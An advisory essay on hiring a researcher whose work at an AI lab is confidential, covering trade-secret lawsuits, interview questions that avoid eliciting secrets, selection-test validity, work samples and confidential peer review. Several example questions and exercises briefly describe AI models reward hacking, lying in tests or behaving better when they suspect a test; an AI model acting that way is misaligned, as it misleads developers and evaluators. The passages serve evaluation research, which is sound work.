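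Outside testing groups also have to be careful about what they say. If METR praised a lab employee for being unusually open with its staff, her employer might suspect she had shared too much. The institute should ask such a group whether a candidate's answers were clear and correct, but not what she told them. This matters most when the candidate still works at the lab.

For Karin, the safest course is to rely on people who have already left the lab. If the institute also needs someone still there, it should send the script to the personnel department and get written permission before calling him. Messaging his personal account would put him at risk, even if he were happy to answer. If the lab refuses, the panel should record the refusal and not hold it against Karin.

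## Interviewing a candidate without asking for secrets

An interview can go wrong more easily than a scripted call to a referee. Karin wants the job, the panel most wants to hear about the work she isn't allowed to describe, and neither side can plan every follow-up question. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, partly over what OpenAI's interviewers had allegedly asked of candidates in a similar position.

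### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees who now work at OpenAI. One of the two, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple and is OpenAI's chief hardware officer. According to Forlini's *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (2026), Apple says OpenAI has hired about 400 former Apple employees.

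Apple alleges that OpenAI told candidates who still worked at Apple to prepare slides for a "Technical Deep Dive" on their work there and to bring design files and prototypes. Interviewers allegedly asked for "Actual parts", such as batteries and circuit boards, for "show and tell" sessions. One candidate wrote that he hadn't known people could take those from the office. Tan allegedly used an internal project name to ask about the plan for an unannounced product. Apple says it found evidence for much of this in messages left on its work devices.

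Some of these requests would be much harder to defend than others. Many employers ask candidates to present past work, but Apple owns its prototypes, so an employee has no right to take one to a competitor. Asking for a project's name is less clearly wrong, because MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the court a website listing Apple's codenames. But asking about the plan for an unannounced product is asking for a secret, even if the product's codename is public.

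Apple brought four claims under federal trade-secret law and two for breach of contract, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. OpenAI denies them. Its post *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) says that the company neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The post does not mention the alleged requests for parts. In court, OpenAI has argued that Apple is trying to present "ordinary job interviews" as theft, and it filed its interview guide in support. Apple replied that the judge should consider only the complaint when deciding whether to dismiss the case.

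The judge, Edward Davila, has so far ruled mainly on what evidence OpenAI must hand over. On 13 October he ordered it to produce a limited set of records quickly and allowed Apple to question three people under oath (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit*, 2026). The next day he said he was "highly likely" to forbid former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, but he called Apple's proposal to inspect every device containing its secrets a "huge ask" (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination. In late October the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details of its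 recruitment practices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026).

News outlets had apparently not reported a decision on the injunction by early December. If Davila grants the preliminary injunction, it will be a temporary order and not a verdict. No court has found that OpenAI's interviewers asked for the parts or learned any secret from a candidate. OpenAI has also accused a former employee who returned to Apple of sending more than a hundred of its confidential files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this.

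The case concerns hardware staff, so the institute can learn only a limited amount from it about researchers. Karin has no circuit boards to bring, and the closest equivalents would be a copy of her unreleased study, code from her search tool, or slides about her tests. She also remembers a lot of confidential detail, which neither she nor the panel can easily separate from her general experience.

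### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is closer to Karin's situation because it concerns AI engineers. Eight employees left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI alleged that two of them, including a senior engineer named Xuechen Li, had copied its source code around the time they accepted OpenAI's offers.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did but not what OpenAI did, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that too, on 15 June, and did not allow another. She wrote that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade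 Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI appealed in July, so a higher court may reverse the ruling.

Under Lin's rulings, a company that sues a rival must allege facts suggesting that the rival itself acquired or used a secret, or encouraged someone to steal it. Beck Reed Riden notes that in California an employer is not liable merely because a new hire possesses a secret. It is also not enough that her new job is so similar to her old one that she seems sure to use what she knows, although courts in many other places accept that argument.

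Apple's complaint may be stronger on this point because it alleges that OpenAI's own interviewers requested the material. In April 2026, a federal judge in California barred the defendants in a separate dispute between two AI data companies from using information they had allegedly obtained by interviewing and then hiring the other firm's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026).

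OpenAI won against xAI, but Li lost his job offer. Early in xAI's separate case against him, Lin temporarily barred him from communicating about generative AI with anyone at OpenAI (Reuters, 2025), and OpenAI then withdrew the offer. Li was accused of copying files, which is far more serious than saying too much in an interview. Still, a candidate usually has less money for lawyers than the organisation interviewing her, and a careless question could harm her more than it harms the panel.

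### General skill and specific secrets

People may take their general skill and experience to a new job, but not their old employer's secrets. In Daily Journal's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* (2026), the law professor Orly Lobel says that people who could not promote their experience would get no outside offers. In her view, an employer goes too far when it seeks secret materials or asks questions "calculated to elicit proprietary information rather than transferable expertise."

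Another law professor, Elizabeth Rowe, told the same newspaper that a court would ask whether the candidate understood that she was bound by confidentiality, and whether the interviewer knew he was in effect asking her to break it. Rowe added that acquiring a secret by improper means can create liability even if nobody uses it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reads federal law the same way. The institute therefore could not defend an improper question just by showing that it ignored the answer.

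Karin knows how to test models for deception. She can write a scenario in which a model would gain by lying, and check that the result reflects deception rather than confusion. She can use these skills anywhere. But her lab probably treats the exact scenarios it used, the scores its models got and the score at which it would delay a release as secrets.

Karin's knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. If her lab spent six months on a method that did not work, knowing that could save a rival six months, so it may be a trade secret. To her it probably feels like experience. Rowe says the two are especially hard to tell apart for senior people who helped develop the information.

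A panel can check each question by asking whether a good researcher who had never worked at the lab could answer it well. Such a researcher could explain how to check whether a test for deception works, but not which of the lab's own tests had failed, so a panel that asks about those failures is probably asking for a secret. This rule of thumb is not a legal test, and Karin could still reveal something confidential when answering a proper question.

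### Which evaluators face the most risk

A rival lab faces the most risk because it could profit from the answer immediately. Its interviewers may also include Karin's former colleagues, who know the project names and which questions would reveal the most. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies that hire several people from one competitor to take particular care during recruitment and to consider extra training and written assurances for the new hires.

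A university is less likely to build a competing product, but it often asks candidates to speak to the whole department. If Karin mentioned a secret there, forty people might hear it, including visitors and professors who advise other labs. Her talk should cover only published work or new work she has done independently.

Grantmakers usually collect written applications and send them to outside reviewers, some of whom may work at rival labs. If they ask for "full technical details of previous work", applicants may write down secrets that are then passed to competitors. Grantmakers should instead ask for public work and a short description of the applicant's role, with a warning next to the box not to include confidential information.

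Government bodies have a different problem, because freedom-of-information laws may cover their interview notes. These laws usually exempt trade secrets, but an official has to notice the secret before releasing the file. A regulator may also have legal powers to demand information from Karin's old lab. It should use those powers openly, since the lab may become less cooperative if it suspects the regulator of using job interviews to question its former staff.

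### Before the interview

The institute should send every candidate a written notice with the invitation, at least a week ahead. It could read:

"We want to learn how you think, and we do not want confidential information from any current or former employer. Please do not bring or send us documents, code, data or slides from those jobs unless they are already public. You may decline any question without giving a reason or affecting your score, and we will ask you another of similar difficulty. If you are unsure whether you may discuss something, please leave it out."

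Someone who knows the field but is not on the panel should then check each question against the rule of thumb and send doubtful ones to a lawyer. The reviewer should also check the instructions for any presentation, because asking for "recent work" rather than "published work" could easily lead a candidate to prepare slides about a secret project.

A panel member who used to work at Karin's lab may be the best judge of her answers, but he also knows which secrets to ask for. The panel could let him score her answers while his colleagues ask the follow-up questions.

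### During and after the interview

A panel that lets candidates decline questions needs spare ones ready. If Karin declines one of six questions and the panel moves on, she has five chances to score while another candidate has six. The chair should ask a replacement question immediately, and the score sheet should show only her mark for the replacement.

If a candidate starts to reveal a secret, the chair should interrupt. Suppose that while describing an experiment, Karin mentions the score at which her old lab delays a release. The chair can say, "Please stop there. That may be confidential," and go to the next question. Nobody should write the score down, ask about it or repeat it to colleagues. Afterwards, the chair should note the time and general subject and tell the institute's lawyer, who can decide what else to do.

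The panel should not delete a recording or tear up its notes, because that could look like destroying evidence. In Apple's case, Davila called the company's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. The lawyer should keep the material where the panel cannot reach it. Turning off any AI note-taking service beforehand is also sensible, because the service could send the secret to another company before the chair can interrupt.

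A single slip by a nervous candidate is a poor reason to reject her, and the panel should give her neither credit nor blame for what she revealed. But if she keeps offering secrets after the chair has stopped her, the institute has reason to wonder whether she would protect its secrets.

The file should contain:

- the notice and the date the institute sent it;
- the screened questions, and the replacements the panel used;
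- the names of the panel members and any labs they have worked for;
- the scores, with reasons that refer only to public or hypothetical examples;
- the time and general subject of any slip, without the secret itself.

These records could help or harm the institute in a dispute. OpenAI submitted its interview guide in its defence, but it also has to give Apple information about how it recruits. Lobel calls an inappropriate interview question "powerful evidence of intent". A dated notice and a set of screened questions would be reasonable evidence that the institute did not intend to obtain secrets, if the panel kept to them.

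If the institute appoints Karin, it should have her confirm that she has returned her old employer's property and will not use its confidential information, as Lowenstein Sandler advises.

### Five risky questions and safer versions

| Risky question | What it might reveal | Safer question |
|---|---|---|
| "How did you reduce reward hacking in that model?" | The lab's training methods | "Here is a published method for reducing reward hacking. What is its weakest point, and what experiment would you run next?" |
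| "Can you take us through your slides on the deception tests?" | Unpublished scenarios and scores | "Here is another lab's public safety report. Which of its deception tests would you trust least, and how would you check it?" |
| "What did your unreleased study find?" | A weakness that the lab may not have fixed | "How would you look for weaknesses in the safety training of a model that anyone can download?" |
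| "What did your team try that didn't work?" | Failures that would save a rival time | "How do you decide when to give up on an approach? Use a public example or an invented one." |
| "Could you show us some code from your search tool?" | The lab's property | "How would you search a public set of AI conversations for signs of deception, and how would you show that your tool beats a keyword search?" |

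Reward hacking happens when a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. A researcher who has worked on it should be able to criticise a published method's measurements, suggest how a model might get around the method, and design a test that would show whether she is right. She can do all of this without describing her old lab's solution.

The second question uses another lab's report because Karin could hardly criticize her own lab's report without using inside knowledge. She might also break a non-disparagement clause, if she has signed one.

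The safer questions show how well Karin reasons now, but not whether she built the search tool or wrote the study. The panel can ask about her role if her contract allows it, but for the rest it has to rely on other evidence, such as her former manager's reference.

### Follow-up questions

An interviewer often learns little from a candidate's first answer, because the candidate can pick up the vocabulary of AI safety from papers and blog posts, and general statements are hard to get wrong. A good follow-up is to give her a new result and ask what it means, since she cannot answer that by repeating a phrase she has learned.

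Suppose the panel describes a published test in which a model lies in 40% of runs. When the researchers reword the scenario, the figure falls to 20%. The panel asks for two possible explanations and a way to tell them apart.

A vague candidate might answer that evaluations are sensitive to wording and that she would build a more robust and diverse set of tests. That is true, but she could say it about almost any result. Karin might answer that the new wording could have made the model suspect a test and behave better, or that the model might not have understood that lying would help it. To test the second explanation, she would ask the model, in separate runs, what would happen if it lied. If it answered correctly as often as with the old wording, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation. The panel could then tell her that the model answered correctly less often, and ask what she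 would do next.

The most natural follow-up to a good answer is "Did that work when you tried it?" It is also the most dangerous, because Karin could reveal an unpublished result with a single word. Asking "What would you expect to happen?" tests the same understanding without requiring her to disclose the result.

The panel can also misjudge people with this method. An expert may sound vague because she is checking each sentence for secrets, especially if the topic is close to her old work. If Karin hesitates over deception tests, the panel should switch to a public subject further from her old job and see whether her answers improve. Some excellent researchers think slowly or are working in a second language, and may do better with the first question in writing and a few minutes to prepare.

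Other candidates will seem better than they are. A quick, confident candidate can improvise plausible explanations of an experiment without being able to run it, and a candidate in a video interview may be reading answers from an AI model. The panel needs at least one member who can tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. A foundation or ministry without one should borrow someone from a university, after checking that this person does not also advise a rival lab.

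## Testing ability directly

To find out whether Karin can run experiments, not just discuss them, the institute can give her a new problem made entirely from public material. She can then show the panel all of her work, and since every candidate gets the same problem, the panel can compare her with those who have published for years. The task needs the same screening for secrets as the interview questions.

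Like the interview, a test shows what Karin can do now, not what she did at her old lab. But if she builds a good search tool for the institute, her claim to have built one at the lab becomes more plausible. Even a test lasting weeks can't show whether she would persist with a hard project for two years. And when the panel sets the problem, it learns little about how well she judges which problems are worth working on, which matters a great deal in someone who will lead a team.

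### How well tests predict performance

Psychologists usually judge a selection method by its validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. For two decades the standard figures came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In 2021, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recalculated these figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, and most fell.

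| Method | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Exceeded in about nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the panel scores the answers against a written scale. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the actual job. Length of experience, in the last row of the table, predicted almost nothing, which is a reason to be cautious about giving much weight to Karin's three years at a frontier lab. But the figure covers years in any job and doesn't account for where people spent them.

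Most of the fall comes from a dispute over range restriction. Suppose an employer hires only the applicants who did best on a test. Its staff then all have high scores, so among them the test seems to have little to do with who performs well, even if it separated good applicants from bad ones. Researchers can measure job performance only for the people the employer hired, so they raise the correlation they observe to estimate what it would have been among all applicants. If the employer took the top half on the test alone, the spread of scores is 40% smaller among staff than among applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by two-thirds.

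But *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in about four-fifths of the studies, researchers tested existing staff whom the employer had chosen in some other way. The spread of scores then usually shrinks by less than 10%. Earlier reviewers had taken large corrections for this shrinkage, known as range restriction, from the minority of studies that needed them and applied them to the rest. One review of structured interviews, for example, found a raw correlation of 0.28, which rose to 0.37 after correcting for errors in supervisors' ratings and to 0.51 after also correcting for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues kept the first correction, dropped the second, and averaged the result with a newer review to get 0.42.

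Another reason the figure for work samples fell is that the 1998 figure was based on a 1974 review, while the new one uses a 2005 analysis of 54 studies.

*A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* (Ones and Viswesvaran, 2023) argues that the new figures are too low. Existing staff are a narrow group too, it points out, since employers dismiss weak recruits during probation and promote the best people out of the job. Ones and Viswesvaran say Sackett's team assumed this narrowing was small without measuring it. Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* with US government data on about 38,000 people. They estimated that applicants' scores were only 6% more spread out than those of staff, whereas Hunter's analysis of older data had put the difference at about 50%.

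That argument is mainly about tests of general cognitive ability, which the institute doesn't plan to use. It matters less for the methods in the table. When Sackett's team added back a modest correction, the estimates rose only to 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.36 for work samples.

These studies cover ordinary jobs and seldom researchers, which is a bigger problem for the institute. They also rely mostly on supervisors' ratings, as Sackett and colleagues acknowledge, and supervisors may value reliability and good temper more than an odd idea that takes three years to produce results. In the same reply, Sackett and colleagues recommend using the averages to identify promising methods and warn against reading them as estimates for any one employer. The institute can reasonably conclude that fixed questions and a written scale work better than a friendly chat, and that a test should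 resemble the job, but it has no good estimate of how well either method would predict Karin's research.

In the American data, Black candidates scored on average 0.67 standard deviations below white candidates on work samples, but only 0.23 below in structured interviews. An institute that relied on a work sample alone could therefore reject many more Black candidates than one that relied on structured interviews, with little or no gain in accuracy.

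### Picking one of ten applicants

Suppose ten people apply and the institute hires the top scorer, using a method with a coefficient of 0.4. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, that person has about a 24% chance of being the best of the ten, compared with 10% for someone picked at random. This is a large improvement on chance, but the institute would still turn down the best applicant about three times in four. The top scorer also has roughly a 74% chance of being better than the average applicant and would, on average, be about fourth best.

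Combining methods helps if they measure different things. Sackett and colleagues estimate that six common methods together would reach a validity of about 0.61. The top scorer of ten applicants would then be about 0.9 standard deviations better than the average applicant, up from 0.6. Two critics doubted that any employer would use all six, and the institute won't. But a structured interview, a work sample and scripted references together should do better than any one of them.

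### Three formats

The table compares three tests the institute could run. The costs are based on paying $100 an hour for the work sample and $15,000 a month for the trial.

| | Two-hour critique | Paid work sample | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the candidate does | Finds the faults in a public paper | Builds something with open models and data | Joins the team for one to three months |
| Cost per candidate | About three hours of staff time | About $1,000 in pay and computing, and five hours of staff time | $15,000 to $45,000 in pay, and a day a week of a supervisor's time |
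| What it misses | Whether she can build anything | Choice of problem, teamwork, work on very large systems | Persistence over years |
| If she still has a job | Takes one evening | Takes a weekend; her contract may forbid paid outside work | Usually means resigning or taking unpaid leave |
| If she is on paid leave | Usually possible as part of an application | She may have to do it unpaid or wait | Her contract will normally forbid it until the leave ends |

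#### The critique

Two specialists should choose a paper of ten to fifteen pages and separately write down its main faults before any candidate sees it. The paper should not come from a candidate's former lab or deal closely with her confidential work. The candidate gets 90 minutes to read it and write one page on what the paper claims, where its evidence is weakest and what experiment she would run next. The panel then questions her for 30 minutes.

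Suppose the paper reports that a new training method cut a model's rate of lying from 30% to 10%. Before the training, the model answered all 100 test questions and lied in 30 answers. Afterwards it lied in 10, but it also declined to answer 50 questions. It therefore lied in 20% of the answers it gave, so the improvement is much smaller than reported. A good candidate will find this in the paper's appendix, and a very good one will also ask whether the 50 declined questions included the ones the model used to lie about.

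Two panel members should score each part separately before they compare marks.

| Score | Finding faults | Proposing an experiment | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes complaints that would fit any paper | Asks for more data or more models | Repeats the written answer |
| 3 | Finds a real fault, but not its effect on the result | Proposes a workable test that might not settle the matter | Corrects a mistake when the panel points it out |
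| 5 | Finds a serious fault and estimates its effect | Proposes a cheap test whose possible results would support different conclusions | Changes her view for a good reason and defends it against a bad one |

They can give a 2 or a 4 to answers that fall in between. A candidate who finds a real fault that both specialists missed should get full credit for it. It is practical to give the critique to everyone on a shortlist. But some people are excellent at critiquing other people's experiments and never finish their own, so a high score should lead to a second test before any offer.

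#### The paid work sample

A natural task for Karin is to build a tool that searches public AI conversations for signs of deception. The institute would prepare 2,000 conversations, have specialists mark the 100 in which the model deceived the user, and keep those marks hidden from the candidates. Every candidate gets the same open model, the same computing budget, and eight hours to spread over a week as they like. Karin hands in the tool and a two-page report, and defends both for 45 minutes.

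The panel needs a baseline for Karin's tool, such as a keyword search. Suppose each method is allowed to wrongly flag 38 honest conversations, and the keyword search finds 30 of the 100 deceptive ones while Karin's tool finds 75. The panel scores the result from 1, for a tool no better than the keyword search, to 5, for one that clearly beats what an AI model builds from a single instruction. It gives up to 5 more marks for how candidly the report describes the tool's mistakes. The defence is worth 10 marks, half the total.

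Two specialists might need a week to prepare the conversations, but the institute can reuse the conversations if candidates don't share them. Eight hours is a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job or small children, so the institute should ask it only of finalists and pay them whether or not it hires them. An employed candidate should use her own computer and check whether her employer would own what she writes. If her visa is tied to her employer, she may be unable to accept the money.

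#### The trial

A short test mostly shows how well someone works when she is trying her hardest. Sackett and colleagues give the example of soldiers repairing a broken radio while an observer fills in a checklist. Most will do their best for an hour, but they may not work that way over an ordinary month. A trial comes closer to ordinary work, and it is the only one of these formats that would let the institute watch Karin lead other people.

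In the first week, she should choose one of three problems or propose her own, and explain her choice in writing, which gives the panel some evidence of her judgement about problems. She and her supervisor then agree what a good result would be after two weeks and at the end. The supervisor and a colleague each score her progress, choice of problem and work with others from 1 (well below the institute's usual hires) to 5 (well above them). Someone who has not met her scores the final report, because the supervisor may have come to like her.

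The evidence for trials is old. The 1998 review reported a coefficient of 0.44 for them, and Sackett and colleagues left them out of their new estimates for lack of information. The true figure may well be lower, since the new estimates were lower for most of the other methods. A one-month trial also favours people who already know the institute's tools, and one that requires candidates to resign favours people with savings. Some of the best candidates will refuse a trial. The institute could instead make an ordinary appointment with a probation period and the same written goals, which gives the candidate a salary and a contract from the start. Whether either option is worth the expense depends on how expensive a bad appointment would be.

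### AI assistance

AI models can now do much of an eight-hour task. Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (August 2026) that work done almost entirely by AI, at the standard of papers in major theoretical computer science conferences, was becoming more frequent. Before using its work sample, the institute should therefore give the task to a leading model with a single instruction and score the result. If the model's tool finds 74 of the 100 deceptive conversations, Karin's 75 is almost no evidence of her ability, and the panel needs a harder task.

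A ban on AI would be hard for the institute to enforce when people work at home, and it would penalise those who obey it. It would also mean testing a way of working that the labs have largely given up. A ban makes more sense for the critique, which is short enough to supervise and is meant to show what Karin notices by herself.

Allowing AI is more realistic. But in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a blog post about judging researchers, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks, "are we rewarding good prompting and access to the pricier AI models?" Rewarding good prompting seems fair, since it is now part of the job. Access to a better model is not a skill, so the institute can give every candidate the same model and the same budget. Fortnow also expects that once evaluators use authors' own statements about AI to judge them, people will word those statements carefully, perhaps misleadingly.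 The institute should therefore collect the full record of each candidate's exchanges with the model, which is harder to make misleading.

The record doesn't show how much the candidate understood, so the panel has to ask her. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends oral examinations because a student may prepare with AI but must explain and correct the work herself in the room. It suggests asking what fails if one condition is removed, or having the student find out why an argument fails. Both kinds of question also work well for experiments.

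For example, the panel could ask Karin what would happen if the institute ran her tool on a million conversations, of which only one in a thousand was deceptive. In the test, the tool found 75% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones, so about two flags in three were right. In the million conversations, it would find 750 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 20,000 honest ones. Someone who understands the tool will quickly see that nearly all the flags would be wrong, and might suggest a slower second check on everything it flags. Someone who accepted the model's code without understanding it may just repeat that the tool is 75% accurate.

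Oral defence is unfair in its own way. In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, one speaker warns that it favours people with irrelevant advantages such as eloquence, confidence, attractiveness and native fluency. He also worries that a handful of people could end up judging a vague quality called "taste". A written scale and two independent scorers reduce both risks but don't remove them. The panel can also let candidates answer with a diagram or a few lines of code.

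On balance, the institute should let candidates use AI in the work sample and give the defence at least half the marks. A candidate who directed a model well and can explain every important choice has shown the skill the institute is hiring for.

### Published papers and understanding

The same difficulty now affects people who publish freely. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers fear that authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

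STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. At least one author must present and be visible. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn.

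The organisers also limited each author to five papers, partly to control the number of submissions. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC lists 1,665. Submissions have also risen outside theory. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference closer to Karin's field, received 60,000 for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

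STOC calls its rules experiments, and authors will not hear its decisions until February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos help. They are probably a weaker check than an oral defence, because an author can rehearse a talk that a model wrote and nobody interrupts to ask what happens if an assumption fails. Only one author has to appear, so if Karin's 2024 paper had come with a video, the first author would probably have given the talk and the institute would have learned nothing about the fourth author.

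Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty want to change how university departments hire. Departments would consider at most three works dating from July 2026 or later, chosen by the candidate, plus any number of earlier ones. They would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for instance in a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or in longer technical interviews. Fortnow once asked applicants to upload a single paper for his department to read, but says he isn't sure someone always read it.

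This would help people who have published little, since a candidate with thirty recent papers could submit no more of them than a candidate with three. It would help Karin less, because she has published nothing since July 2026 and the limit doesn't apply to earlier work. But both the proposal and the STOC rule support Etingof and Gerovitch's view that papers alone are no longer decisive evidence of ability. The institute should therefore hold Karin's lack of recent papers against her less than it would have a few years ago.

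## Checking confidential work without publishing it

Even with a work sample and her former manager's reference, the institute has no independent expert's view of Karin's unreleased study, because nobody outside the lab has read it. The lab could let an expert read it without publishing it. British universities already submit confidential research for grading, and the rules they follow are a good starting point.

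### The British rules for confidential research

Every few years, the UK's higher-education funding bodies grade universities' research in an exercise called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps decide how much public money each university gets. Each university chooses which pieces of research to submit, and panels of experts grade them. Under the rules for the next round, REF 2029 (2025), a university can submit a confidential report that its staff wrote for a company, a government body or another sponsor. Suppose a chemist wrote such a report for a drug company in 2024. The procedure would be:

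1. The university gets the company's permission to submit the report, and confirms this when it submits.
2. The university names any panel members who it believes have a commercial or other conflict of interest, such as a consultant to a rival drug company.
3. If the REF team asks for the report, the university has to provide it. Only the team and the people involved in the assessment may see it, and all of them are under a confidentiality agreement.
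4. The panel grades the report on the same basis as published work.
5. The REF leaves the report out when it publishes the list of what universities submitted.
6. The REF team destroys the report as soon as the assessment no longer requires it.

The university needs the company's permission before submitting the report, because submitting it without permission would break the university's promise to the company, even if the panel kept it confidential. The university also has to name people with conflicts of interest, because someone who advises a rival can't forget what they have read, even if they never repeat it.

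The rules also protect the assessors. Universities submit case studies about the effects of their research outside academia, and REF 2029 (2025) guidance on these lets a panel chair withhold commercially sensitive material from particular members. Otherwise, an assessor who later developed something similar might be accused of theft.

King's College London's *REF 2021 Impact Case Study Guidance* explains how the last round handled classified research. The university had to ask the REF director for permission in advance, giving only the broad nature of the work, how sensitive it was and what security clearance a reader would need. The director would agree only if the ordinary confidentiality rules were not enough and the REF could find assessors with the right clearance and expertise and no direct conflict of interest. The rest of the panel saw only the outline. For the 2029 round, the REF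 team is working with the government on a similar route and has promised full guidance during 2026. It also plans to have enough cleared assessors to grade classified and unclassified work consistently.

The institute can't submit Karin's study to the REF, because a university may submit only research that it made possible. The REF also grades universities rather than individuals, so its procedure does little to establish who did the work. But its definition of research is useful, because it excludes routine testing and includes the development of new ways to test. If Karin only ran a colleague's script before each release, that was routine testing, but designing the tests would count as research.

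### American universities and classified work

Some American universities refuse to count secret work at all. Arizona State University's *Classified Research* (1986, last revised in March 2026) restricts classified research on campus. One condition of the policy is that the university will not consider such work in decisions about appointments, tenure, promotion or merit pay. The university reasons that teaching and research belong together, so research should be open and staff should be completely free to publish it.

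The University of Alaska Fairbanks required work to occur in a public forum to count towards promotion and tenure. In *question about confidential research products*, an email to a colleague, Henrichs (2015) concluded that confidential work could not count unless the university changed this rule. She wrote that the few staff who did classified research were unusually senior, and that the university advised them to do plenty of unclassified research too, "so there is something for peers to review." However, the university did consider secret work in performance evaluations. A sponsor such as the Office of Naval Research could tell a supervisor that it was satisfied with the quality of someone's work without revealing what the work was.

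Other universities accept secret research under certain conditions. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* (2010) allows it in rare cases, if the restrictions on publishing will not harm anyone's chances of promotion, tenure or contract renewal. The researcher must explain in advance how she will ensure this, but the policy does not describe how a promotion committee should judge a paper it can't read. Under the University of Virginia's *Procedures for conducting classified research at UVA*, staff must receive counselling about how a classified project could affect their promotion and tenure, but counselling does not prevent those effects.

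Arizona State's rule is a reasonable way to discourage a university's own staff from working in secret, but a poor way to judge how good a researcher is, because it gives classified work no credit regardless of quality. A professor also knows the rule before she takes on a classified project and can keep publishing other work, whereas Karin's employer decided what she could publish. The policy concerns government secrets and does not cover off-campus research, so a department that cited it against her would be applying it beyond its scope.

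The concern about peers is harder to answer. A single expert reading a study in confidence could easily miss a mistake that any of several hundred specialists might find in a public paper, but that review is still much better than none.

### An agreed reader for one study

The REF procedure can be cut down to suit one researcher and one document. Karin would start by asking her old lab for permission. She should write to its legal or personnel department and not to former colleagues, who could get into trouble for helping her informally. The letter could read:

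"I have applied for a research post at a public institute. I would like one independent expert to visit your offices, read my study of our safety training, and write a one-page assessment for the institute, which would not see the study. You would approve the reader, who would sign a confidentiality agreement and take nothing away. You could remove confidential information from the assessment before the institute received it, but not change its conclusions."

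She can attach a draft memo of no more than two pages to the letter. It should explain in general terms why the lab wanted the study, what she and her colleagues each did, and whether anyone acted on the findings. The lab's lawyers remove whatever they consider confidential before the memo goes to the institute. The institute should ask the lab to confirm that the memo is accurate, because the lawyers may have checked it only for confidential information.

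The institute could propose five possible readers. The lab strikes out anyone it objects to, Karin points out friends and people she has quarrelled with, and the institute picks from the rest. If the lab nominated the reader, it could choose someone who would never embarrass it. The reader should know the subject well, own no shares in the lab and not work for a competitor. The confidentiality agreement has to allow the reader to give the institute an unfavourable verdict, and it should not include a non-disparagement clause.

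He would then spend perhaps two days at the lab, reading on one of its computers. He can judge the study's quality from the finished version, but he needs the version history and experiment logs to judge Karin's part in it. If AI tools did some of the work, the records of her exchanges with them would show who made the main decisions. A short conversation with one colleague could fill some gaps.

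A score of 4 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing how strict the reader is. The REF deals with this by having assessors who can compare classified work with unclassified work. The institute can send its reader two published papers on similar subjects and ask him to score them on the same scale. The panel can read those papers for itself. His verdict might say:

"I read the study, its version history and the logs of the main experiments, and I spoke to one colleague. The central result is sound and the controls are better than in most published work on this subject, but the data do not fully support the last conclusion. I give it 4 out of 5, and I gave the two published papers 3 and 4. A colleague suggested the original question, and Karin Dahl designed the experiments and wrote nearly all of the analysis. The company removed two sentences about the method, but my conclusions do not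 depend on them."

The institute now has a separate opinion on the study's quality and on Karin's part in it, without learning anything about how the lab trains its models. It still has to decide how much weight to give one person's verdict. Karin also chose the study, so the verdict covers her best work rather than her average work.

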